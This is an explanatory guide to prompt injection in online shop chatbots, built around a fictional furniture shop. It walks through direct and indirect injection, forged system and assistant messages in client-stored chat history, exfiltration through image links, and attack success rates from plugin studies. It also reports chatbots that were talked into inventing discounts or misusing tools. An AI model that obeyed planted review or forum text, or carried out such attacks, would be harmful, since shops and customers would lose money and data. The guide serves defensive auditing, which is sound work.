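# Prompt injection in online shop features: securing chat, review and order assistants by separation

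## How a shop's language-model features work and why outside text can steer them

Prompt injection is input text that makes a language model follow the text's author instead of the developer who built the application. It matters to online shops because many now use language models to advise customers, summarize reviews and handle orders. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces another text. Shops usually rent access to a commercial model and write software around it, or install a plugin that provides both, rather than train their own. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins and found them on 10,417 websites of all kinds in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. These counts overstate the number of working chatbots, since only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers tried had one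 that answered.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of its list for LLM applications, for the third year in a row. That position came from practitioners' judgement. By recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to prevent injection. That is plausible, but there would also be few recorded incidents if practitioners overrated the risk.

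The example here is Tarnbrook, a fictional furniture shop with three language-model features. The advice chat answers questions about sizes, materials and care. The review summary condenses each product's customer reviews into a short paragraph, and runs on the server whenever new reviews come in, without anyone typing a prompt. The order assistant, available to logged-in customers, can look up orders, start returns and issue credits.

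### One question, from browser to answer

A customer opens the order assistant and asks whether the oak sideboard they ordered last week will fit through a 78-centimetre door, and whether they can return it if it doesn't. The browser sends the question, along with a cookie that identifies the customer's session, to Tarnbrook's server rather than directly to the model. In the plugins that Kaya and colleagues traced, either the website's own server or a plugin company's server passes the request to the model's provider.

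Tarnbrook's server then has to build the model's whole input from scratch, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. In this step, called prompt assembly, the shop's software joins instructions, history, retrieved text and the customer's message into one input. The input starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which at Tarnbrook cover tone, the subjects it may discuss and the returns policy. A description of the available tools goes with the system prompt, and the earlier conversation follows. The server also searches the shop's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval, and the technical literature calls the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Here the search finds the supplier's data sheet for the sideboard and two reviews by buyers with narrow hallways.

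Each message has a message role, a label (system, user, assistant or tool) that identifies its source for the model. Software then converts the messages and their roles into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how special tokens separate one type of message from the next, so the labels are in the same sequence as the text they label. The whole sequence has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

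The model writes its output one token at a time, each in the light of all the tokens before it. Its first output here is a tool call, a structured request that software run an action: look up this customer's latest order. The model has no access to the order database. It produces the name of a tool and some arguments, and code on Tarnbrook's server either runs the action or refuses. The server adds the order record to the input and calls the model a second time. The model now has this in front of it:

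| Part of the input | Message role | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions | system | Tarnbrook's developers |
| Earlier conversation | user and assistant | the customer and the model |
| Data sheet for the sideboard | depends on the shop's software | the supplier |
| Two reviews | depends on the shop's software | other customers |
| The question | user | the customer |
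| Request to look up the order | assistant | the model |
| Order record | tool | the order system, plus a courier's remark |

The data sheet, the reviews and the courier's remark are third-party text, meaning text in the prompt that neither the shop nor the current customer wrote. The customer asked an ordinary question about a doorway and doesn't know that the prompt now includes text from four outside authors.

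On the second call, the model answers that the sideboard will go through on its end and that the customer has 30 days to return it. The server sends this answer to the browser, and displaying it can also send data out. If the chat window shows images, the browser fetches each one from the address in the answer, and that address can contain data. Web requests, links, images, e-mail and messages make up the feature's outbound access, meaning every route by which data can leave it.

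### Why the model gets instructions and data in one sequence

A programmer sees the rows of that table as different kinds of input, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence shows which tokens are commands and which are data to work on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for commands and data in AI 100-2e2025, its 2025 classification of attacks on AI systems. NIST (2025) compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack web developers have known about for decades.

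SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose Tarnbrook's order page built its queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a line of SQL. A visitor could type a character that ends the value early and add SQL of their own, and the database would run the addition as a command. The cure is a parameterised query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

The program sends this line and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database takes its command only from the line and fills the gap with the input as a plain value, so it looks for an order with that number, whatever the visitor typed.

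The name "prompt injection" comes from this comparison. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointing out that developers were building products on the model by joining strings, just as careless programmers build SQL queries. Willison hoped the fix for SQL injection would work here too, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had two such slots, but attacks through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that such "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models then available.

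The two slots fail because they exist only in the interface, and the model still predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Putting the data in quotation marks doesn't solve the problem either. Goodside suggested passing the text to be translated as a quoted string, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get round the quotes. In SQL, a grammar determines where a quoted value ends, whereas for a model a closing quotation mark is another token that makes some continuations more likely than others.

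These features are also hard to protect because developers want the input to influence the output. A review summary has to change when the reviews change, and an advice chat should switch to Spanish when a customer asks it to. Developers would need a formal test that distinguishes wanted from unwanted influence, and nobody has one for ordinary language.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far to trust the SQL comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a complete fix. NIST and the NCSC agree on the flaw, and the warning is about the fix. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into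 acting on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of the trick and the damage it does. Where a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool.

An auditor can therefore assume that the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At Tarnbrook, a reviewer whose text reaches the order assistant could issue credits unless something outside the model prevents it.

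### Injection, jailbreaks and honest mistakes

Direct injection comes from the person using the feature. A Tarnbrook customer writes a message disguised as a new shop policy, and the order assistant issues a credit that the shop does not owe, since no code compares the credit with the order. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry for this risk in the previous edition of the list, describes a more serious case, in which an attacker gets a customer support chatbot to search private data stores and send e-mails.

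In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the feature reads, without the user's involvement. For example, someone posts a review that comments on a product's drawers but also includes a sentence addressed to the model, and the summary on the product page stops mentioning that the drawers stick. Researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model until Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They planted instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on the Bing Chat of early 2023 and on test applications built on GPT-4.

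Direct and indirect injection require different access, which helps when tracing an attack's route. An attacker only needs to query the feature to inject instructions directly. Indirect injection, in NIST's terms, requires control over a resource that the model will take in, and its victim is often the feature's own user.

Some cases are harder to classify as direct or indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues mention attackers who get people to copy a text and paste it into a chat. If a Tarnbrook customer pastes in a "measuring guide" from some website, the hidden instruction arrives with the role of user, even though a stranger wrote it and the customer is innocent. That is indirect injection, and it shows that a message role records who delivered a text, which may not be who wrote it. Injection also doesn't require an attacker. OWASP's entry describes a company that puts an instruction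 in a job advertisement to catch AI-written applications, and an applicant's model that processes it inadvertently. A supplier's data sheet containing a line meant for the supplier's own sales software could affect Tarnbrook's model in the same way.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the restrictions that the model's provider has placed on its output. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, and NIST counts jailbreaks among the direct attacks. Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from injections by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves the provider and an untrusted user, while an injection also involves the application's developer, who sets separate rules. If somebody talks Tarnbrook's advice chat into writing instructions for a weapon, the provider's rules have failed and the shop is embarrassed. A request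 to credit 40 euros to an account breaks no provider's rule and is harmful only in a shop where the model can issue credits. A model's good record against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse such a request.

Models also make mistakes when no one is trying to manipulate them. The order assistant may misread a depth of 45 centimetres as 54, or promise 60 days for a return where the policy allows 30. OWASP lists such errors separately from prompt injection, as misinformation, in seventh place in 2026. The remedies differ, since better source material helps against a wrong measurement but not against a hostile review. After a failure, it is therefore useful to establish whether the model was following someone's text, and whose. The damage may be the same either way. A credit issued in error costs as much as one obtained by fraud, and a limit on credits stops both. OWASP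 classes harmful actions that follow unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output as excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Training models to rank their instructions

Since the input has no built-in separation, model providers have tried to train models to make one. This idea is called the instruction hierarchy, and Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set it out in April 2024. They compared LLM applications to a computer on which every program runs with the highest privileges, and proposed ranks like those of an operating system, with the system message first, the user's message below it, and third-party content such as tool output at the bottom.

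Rank matters only when instructions conflict. A model acting as a car salesman should agree to speak Spanish, which is compatible with its orders, but not to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned. To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, they split requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For misaligned instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, and to refuse when it could not proceed.

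This suits some of Tarnbrook's features better than others. Wallace and colleagues regard summarising as a closed task, in which the model should never follow instructions inside the text. That fits the review summary. In the advice chat, customers give legitimate instructions, so the model has to check each one against the system prompt, and it can wrongly follow an instruction or wrongly refuse one. The GPT-3.5 Turbo that the researchers trained in 2024 resisted many more attacks, including types absent from its training, but sometimes refused harmless requests.

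The approach has since become normal practice. According to *When Context Gets Root* (August 2026), providers deliberately train models to respect roles, and ordinary conversation data strengthens this behavior because the model in those conversations nearly always obeys the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels instead of Wallace and colleagues' three and treating violations of the top level as more serious than violations of lower levels.

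This training makes the model less likely to follow the wrong author, but that is still a learned tendency. David C counts it among the methods that impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The training also depends on correct labels. If Tarnbrook's software pastes a review into the system message, the training makes the model more likely to follow any instructions in the review. *When Context Gets Root* calls correct labelling a security requirement, and Kaya and colleagues measured much higher attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) where plugins had broken the boundaries between roles.

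### Separations that software can enforce

OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP (2026) quoted its founder, Steve Wilson, making the same point when it announced the new list. NIST also recommends designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible whenever a model receives untrusted input. It suggests using several models with different permissions, or narrow, well-defined interfaces to untrusted sources. For a shop like Tarnbrook, this advice amounts to four separations, which ordinary software can enforce around a model that has no such separations internally.

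One place to separate text by source is the prompt. The server tracks who wrote each piece of text and assigns it a matching role, so that a review never has the shop's authority.

Another separation is between reading and deciding. A quarantined model is a model call that reads untrusted text but has no tools and returns only a restricted output, such as a rating or a choice from a fixed list. A privileged model chooses the actions, and the software keeps untrusted text away from it. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that supports this separation. While a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model reading a stranger's review of a sideboard shouldn't be able to issue credits, because the stranger can't.

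Ordinary code sits between the model and its actions and treats every tool call as a request. It checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the shop would grant the credit. These checks don't depend on why the model made the call.

The last separation is between the feature and the outside world. The software allows requests only to destinations on an allow-list, so if a manipulated answer contains an image address with a customer's details in it, the browser never sends the request.

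## Listing the ways in and the damage each could do

An auditor can start by listing, for each feature, every text that reaches the prompt. For each text, the auditor notes who can write it, whether the shop stores it, and what the model can see and do while reading it. The code that assembles the prompt is a better source for this list than the design documents, because developers tend to add fields after the design is written. It also helps to save a few complete inputs exactly as the server sends them to the model's provider, and to trace every sentence in them back to an author.

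If a stranger can fill in any part of a field, the field counts as third-party text, even when the customer submits it. This includes delivery notes, file names and account names.

A stored instruction can keep affecting people who have never dealt with its author. An instruction typed into a chat usually has no effect after the conversation ends, but one in a review can take effect every time the model reads the review, until somebody deletes it.

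Each feature determines what the model can see and do. Tarnbrook's review summary and order assistant both read reviews, but a hostile review can only spoil a paragraph in the summary, whereas it might trigger a credit in the order assistant. So each combination of text and feature needs its own row.

### The inventory for Tarnbrook

Tarnbrook's features take in text from more sources than the question about the doorway involved. The search field passes what customers type to the advice chat, which writes a short answer above the results. The advice chat also fetches pages from a public forum about furniture care. The order assistant accepts photos and PDF files for damage claims and reads earlier e-mails about the order. In the table, "order access" means the model can see the customer's orders and address and request returns and credits.

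| Way in | Feature | Who can write the text | Where it stays | What the model can see and do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | advice chat | any visitor | in the conversation | sees public documents, answers that visitor |
| Chat box | order assistant | the logged-in customer | in the conversation | order access |
| Search field | advice chat | any visitor, or anyone who sends out a ready-made search link | in the link | sees public documents, answers whoever opens the link |
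| Reviews | review summary | any customer | on the product page | sees the product's reviews, writes a paragraph for all visitors |
| Reviews | order assistant | any customer | on the product page | order access |
| Supplier data | order assistant | the supplier's staff | in the product database | order access |
| Uploads | order assistant | the customer, or whoever made the file | with the return | order access |
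| E-mails | order assistant | anyone who writes to support and names the order | in the support archive | order access |
| Forum pages | advice chat | any forum member | on the forum's server, where the author can change it | sees public documents, answers with links |
| Tool results | order assistant | couriers, and customers who leave delivery notes | in the order record | order access |

Six of the ten rows end in order access, and in five of those a stranger may have written the text. Tarnbrook's developers probably never decided to let reviewers influence credits. They added reviews to the order assistant so it could answer questions about hallways, which put the reviews in a prompt that already had the credit tool. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots that read reviews at 13 of 100 shops, so the arrangement is not rare.

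Developers also overlook the search field because it doesn't look like a chat. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes an assistant whose search field had weaker filters than its chat.

Tool results can contain an attacker's text, even though they come from the shop's own systems and are therefore easy to trust. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, that used a two-cent transfer with instructions in the description field. When the account holder later asks the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the software fetches the description along with the other records. The assistant then delivers a phishing message, a fraudulent message that tries to get the customer to hand over passwords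 or money. The attack requires only a payment from the attacker and an ordinary question from the customer. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection for AI agents, so they have an interest in such findings, but it is clear how the attack works. The bank's records included a stranger's words, and the software passed them on as if they were the bank's. A delivery note at Tarnbrook would reach the assistant in the same way.

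### What attackers want, and what they have got so far

Some people only want free use of the model, so they have Tarnbrook's advice chat write code while Tarnbrook pays the provider's bill. Some of the best-known examples are doubtful. In 2026, screenshots spread that appeared to show a McDonald's chatbot debugging code, but Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites an unnamed source who said an internal investigation had found no evidence for them. Chipotle said that a similar post about its ordering bot, Pepper, was fake and that Pepper did not use generative AI.

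Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* gives a different account of Pepper. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the chat page exchanged messages with its server, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected that server to a coding tool. Chipotle then changed its product to stop this, which makes its earlier denial hard to accept in full. The server did not check that messages came from the company's own chat page, so it answered other programs too. Dezendorf also published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots, including those of Home Depot and Sephora.

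Amazon's case is less disputed. According to Fast Company, people used the company's shopping assistant, Rufus, as a general chatbot between late 2025 and early 2026. A report by the trade publication CIO, reposted on longform.social, describes visitors who got Amazon's bot to write a short program and a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Nobody has published what this cost Amazon. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed about Pepper, thought the activity had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. This misuse harms only the shop, and the loss is probably small until someone automates the requests.

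Another goal is to embarrass the shop. An attacker could get the advice chat to call Tarnbrook's sofas rubbish and post the screenshot. Something similar happened to the parcel company DPD in January 2024, when a customer got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part. The incident embarrassed DPD but did the customer little or no harm. Fast Company describes a worse case, in which Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to get dangerous chemicals. That information could harm people who have never visited the shop.

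Jokes and losses are easiest to confuse when a chatbot invents a discount. In late 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its sales chatbot to agree with whatever the visitor said. The chatbot then agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe, which Fast Company reported was worth $76,000, for one dollar, but no sale followed. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*, written that week, attributes the episode to bored web users who had found that they could make the bot say odd things. The attack was direct injection, but the bot had no means of selling a car.

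A British shop owner came closer to a real loss in February 2026, if an anonymous Reddit post is true. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports the owner's complaint that a customer had talked the shop's chatbot into 25% off, then 80%, and ordered goods for more than £8,000. The owner said the chatbot was only supposed to answer questions overnight and had done so without trouble for six months. The customer spent about an hour getting the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic, steering it towards discounts on an imaginary order and then acting impressed.

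Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the chatbot made up a discount code, which the checkout refused. The customer then paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order's comments, and the owner eventually refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The software check worked, but the dispute arose because the chatbot had been free to promise a discount the checkout would never grant. Such a case harms the owner, though a customer who believed the offer would also have a grievance.

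Fortune (2024) describes a London engineer who told a haggling chatbot at the mattress company Eve Sleep to ignore its instructions and sell a £940 mattress for £500. It refused, and they settled on £870. One refusal is weak evidence, since different wording might have worked, but unlike the British owner's chatbot, this one was built to negotiate prices.

Other attackers want another customer's data. At Tarnbrook, a review could make the order assistant leak the current customer's address through an image link. The customer would suffer first, and the shop would have to answer for the leak. The documented shop-side case is a demonstration by researchers at Cybernews, who exposed the flaw with a single 400-character prompt, as Fisher (2025) reports in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*. WILL's *The pitfalls of AI chatbots in customer service*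 describes a real exposure that involved no injection, in which Sears left a database with millions of chatbot conversations open to the public. An inventory should therefore include where the shop keeps its chat logs.

A supplier or reviewer may also want the model to favour one product over its rivals. For example, the data sheet for one sideboard could include an instruction for the advice chat to describe a competing sideboard as prone to warping. Customers would then buy the worse sideboard, the competitor would lose sales, and Tarnbrook may not notice for months because its accounts would look normal. Counts from the open web show that people do write such text, but there is no well-documented case of it working inside a shop's own feature.

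Phishing in the shop's name does more direct harm to customers. Instructions planted on a forum page can make the advice chat add that the buyer must "confirm" a payment at some address, and the customer trusts the message because it appears in Tarnbrook's own chat. The Bunq test is the clearest demonstration. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that a researcher also got company chatbots to send phishing e-mails from the companies' own addresses.

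### Injected text on the public web

The advice chat reads forum pages, so its exposure depends partly on how much of the open web already contains instructions for models. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) has the most complete count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases and found 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or articles about injection. After checking by hand, the researchers kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

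Most of these injections were not aimed at customers. In the Common Crawl part, site operators had written 80.6%, often to deter or confuse programs that copy their content. Another 17.6% came from outside contributors to platforms, through job postings or marketplace listings, and only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and similar user contributions. In the full set, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 called for a positive review, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Khodayari and colleagues judged that the attempts to extract secrets or make a model run commands were mainly meant for customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data and transactions.

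They also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The attack success rate was 3.9% on plain text and 1.1% on the page's HTML code. Part of that difference, however, arose because long HTML pages overflowed some models' context windows and produced errors instead of summaries. Small models followed the injections 8% of the time on plain text. A developer who wants a shorter prompt might strip a forum page to plain text, which removes the markup showing that a sentence is invisible to human readers. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

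Google published a study of the same archive in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to check whether each was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search assistants, notes meant to improve summaries, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may have started from a very low base.

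A month earlier Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described cases from its monitoring of web traffic. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Another, for a spa, contained instructions to give only positive reviews. Attackers aimed to produce irrelevant output in 28.6% of detections and to destroy data in 14.2%, but without a total these shares can't be turned into counts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer.

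Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon, while Google sees experiments of limited sophistication. Unit 42's own examples mostly fit Google's description. The advertisement with 24 attempts was a planned operation, but a line in a web page instructing any model that reads it to delete its database hardly counts as one.

For Tarnbrook, the chance that a random forum page contains an injection is small. But these studies searched public pages for common phrases, so they would probably miss a carefully worded review written for one shop. A seller who wants to make a rival's sideboard look bad would also choose the page deliberately.

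### When a shop has to stand by an answer

Air Canada and a BMW dealer in Toronto both paid for what a chatbot had told a customer, though nobody had attacked either chatbot. The Air Canada case is the better guide because it led to a ruling by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the application.

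The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that reasonably relying on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

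Other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the case doesn't settle whether suitable terms would have protected it.

The requirement of reasonable reliance probably separates most attacks from *Moffatt*. Someone who orders a chatbot to agree with everything and then asks for a car at one dollar can hardly claim to have believed the answer. But if, through indirect injection, a stranger's review makes Tarnbrook's order assistant promise a 60-day return, an innocent customer who reads the promise has as much reason to believe it as Moffatt had. The shop might then have to pay for an attack by someone it can't find.

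A claim for misrepresentation compensates the customer's loss, whereas a contract would oblige the shop to keep its promise. Hinojosa argues for treating the promise as a contract under the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business if its own conduct led a reasonable customer to think its agent could make the deal. On this view, a private instruction forbidding the chatbot to give discounts is no defence, because the customer can't see it, and a standard disclaimer shouldn't be one either. Hinojosa concedes that the British discount was a simpler case because of how the customer had behaved.

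The BMW dealer's dispute in 2026 never reached a court. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) recounts that a chatbot named Quinn offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used car, having confused the amount still owing on the loan with a purchase price. The dealer withdrew the offer, which was about $7,000 too high, but reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC called, and paid to limit the bad press. According to Carscoops, the customer said he had not known he was dealing with AI. UCDA, an association of Ontario car dealers, doubts that the offer was binding. It argues that the customer had replied with a counteroffer, and that Ontario law requires a signed written contract. The association speaks for dealers, but these are ordinary contract arguments that would apply equally to an offer from a human employee.

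A later court decision may matter more for the review summary. According to a news item quoted in ValueSubtracted's forum thread *BMW dealership reinstated the AI offer after hearing from CBC News*, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search overviews. The court treated an overview as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages. The order was interim and concerned a search engine, but if courts reasoned the same way about shops, Tarnbrook could not excuse a false summary by blaming the reviewers.

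Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. In Australia, a retailer can breach the law against misleading conduct if its chatbot misstates a shopper's right to a refund, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*. The article also describes how the hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten its assistant after the assistant explained how to replace an extension-cord plug, a job that is illegal for unlicensed people in Queensland.

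### Ranking the rows

Unit 42 grades the severity of injections by the attacker's intent, rating nonsense output as low, manipulated reviews as medium, unauthorized payments as high, and destroyed or leaked data as critical. That works for injections that have already been found. Before an attack, a shop knows its own features but not the attacker's intent, so it makes more sense to rank each row of the inventory by the damage an injection there could do.

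Three scores from 1 to 3 are enough for a first ranking:

- **Reach** is 1 if the text affects only the person who enters it, 2 if it affects one other customer, and 3 if it can affect many.
- **Privilege** is 1 if the model can only write an answer, 2 if it can also see personal data, and 3 if it can request changes to orders or money.
- **Reversibility** is 1 if the shop can undo the damage by itself, 2 if undoing it takes money or the customer's cooperation, and 3 if nobody can undo it, as with a leaked address.

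| Row | Reach | Privilege | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in the order assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Supplier data in the order assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| E-mail in the order assistant | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Delivery note in a tool result | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Forum page in the advice chat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Chat box of the order assistant | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Review in the summary | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

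The forum page gets a 3 for reversibility because a customer who follows a phishing link may lose a password or savings. The summary gets a 1, assuming Tarnbrook displays it as plain text without links and can regenerate it.

The totals are crude, since a point of reach may not be worth a point of privilege. A row with 3 for both privilege and reversibility should come first whatever its total. The scores also leave out likelihood, because there is too little evidence on how often people attack shops to estimate it. Where two rows tie, the shop can look at who is able to write the text. Any customer can post a review, whereas Tarnbrook has contracts with its suppliers and can trace them, so the reviews in the order assistant come before the data sheets. If the developers take those reviews out of the order assistant's prompt, the top row disappears, and the highest remaining score for a hostile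 review is the 5 at the bottom of the table.

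## Assembling the prompt on the server

Even without the reviews, the order assistant's prompt contains text from several outside authors, and the software that assembles the prompt assigns a role to each text. Kaya and colleagues studied how 17 chatbot plugins do this, seven of them made for WordPress and ten that work on any site. They installed each plugin on a test site, watched its network traffic and worked out where each piece of text went in the prompt. Eight plugins let visitors rewrite the conversation. Of the 15 that could copy text from the shop's own pages, 14 gave it a higher role than intended for such text.

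### How a visitor can write the chatbot's lines

Software outside the model has to store the conversation between calls. Three plugins keep a connection open between browser and server for the whole chat, and the history stays with the connection. The other 14 use separate web requests. Their developers could store the history on a server, leave it with the model's provider, or have the browser send it with every request. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 websites, have the browser send it.

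If Tarnbrook's advice chat used one of these eight, a conversation would go like this:

1. A customer asks whether the oak sideboard also comes in walnut, and the browser sends the question to the server.
2. The model answers that it doesn't. The browser displays the answer and stores both messages.
3. The customer asks about delivery. The browser sends the new question together with the two earlier messages, each with its role.
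4. The server puts the system prompt in front and passes everything to the model.

In step 4, the server doesn't check whether the chatbot wrote the answer that came back in step 3. Visitors can edit the requests their browser sends, so they can change the chatbot's earlier answer or add one it never gave. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted new messages with the role of system. If a visitor adds one, the original system prompt is still in the input, but the model also gets a second set of instructions with the same authority.

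Forging messages makes direct injection stronger because the instruction hierarchy depends on correct labels. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a label from user to system can take a single token. The model then gives the attacker's text the priority meant for the developer's. A forged assistant message works less directly. If the history shows the order assistant already agreeing to a credit, issuing it is a likely continuation.

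Shop owners had little chance of noticing these attacks. The plugins' dashboards displayed the original greeting even when an attacker had replaced it, and they left out every system message, real or forged. For three of the plugins, the forged messages appeared in the model provider's logs, but few owners would think to look there.

### What forged messages achieved

Kaya and colleagues tested this on 300 random websites that used the most popular plugin, trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. Simply asking worked on 1% of them. Adding a forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 chatbots, or 73%.

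The researchers couldn't compare these texts with the originals. They counted an extraction as successful if the answer contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, so a plausible prompt invented by the model would also have counted. But invention can't explain much of the result, because 76% of the extracted prompts closely matched templates in circulation, most of which the plugin's maker had supplied.

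For the laboratory part, the team simulated a shop that sells water bottles, using 35 real product pages. They tested 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024 or 2025, with three system prompts modelled on those from live sites. The loose prompt tells the model to act as a sales agent. The strict one also forbids tasks outside that role, and the third names coding as one of the forbidden tasks. Each attack had one of three goals: to reveal the system prompt, to get a short program written, or to make the chatbot send a suspicious web address to a company-wide Slack channel through its notification tool. The team ran every combination ten times, with these average numbers of successes:

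| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | loose | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| | strict | 6.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | strict, names coding | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Write a program | loose | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| | strict | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| | strict, names coding | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Misuse the notification tool | loose | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
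| | strict | 4.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| | strict, names coding | 6.0 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The column for forged system messages covers only the five OpenAI models, since the others accept just one system message.

A strict system prompt is a simple defence against people who want free use of the model. Attackers who could only send user messages never got a program out of a strictly instructed chatbot. But the wording of the system prompt made almost no difference to how often attackers could misuse the tool, and with forged messages, stricter prompts were associated with more misuse. The tool has its own instructions for when to call it and with what arguments, and a rule against off-topic tasks doesn't cover them.

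The average of 3.7 for user messages combines two very different groups of models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models misused the tool in all ten runs under every system prompt, while the other seven did so at most twice in ten. An auditor can therefore infer little about one model from testing another.

The attacks were also simple. The researchers wrote five versions for each goal and kept the one that did best in trials on some of the models, so a patient attacker could probably succeed more often. A zero in the table means one text failed ten times on each model.

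### Keeping the history on the server

The most direct remedy is for the browser to send only the new message and a conversation number:

`{"conversation": "c71f09...", "text": "Does it come in walnut?"}`

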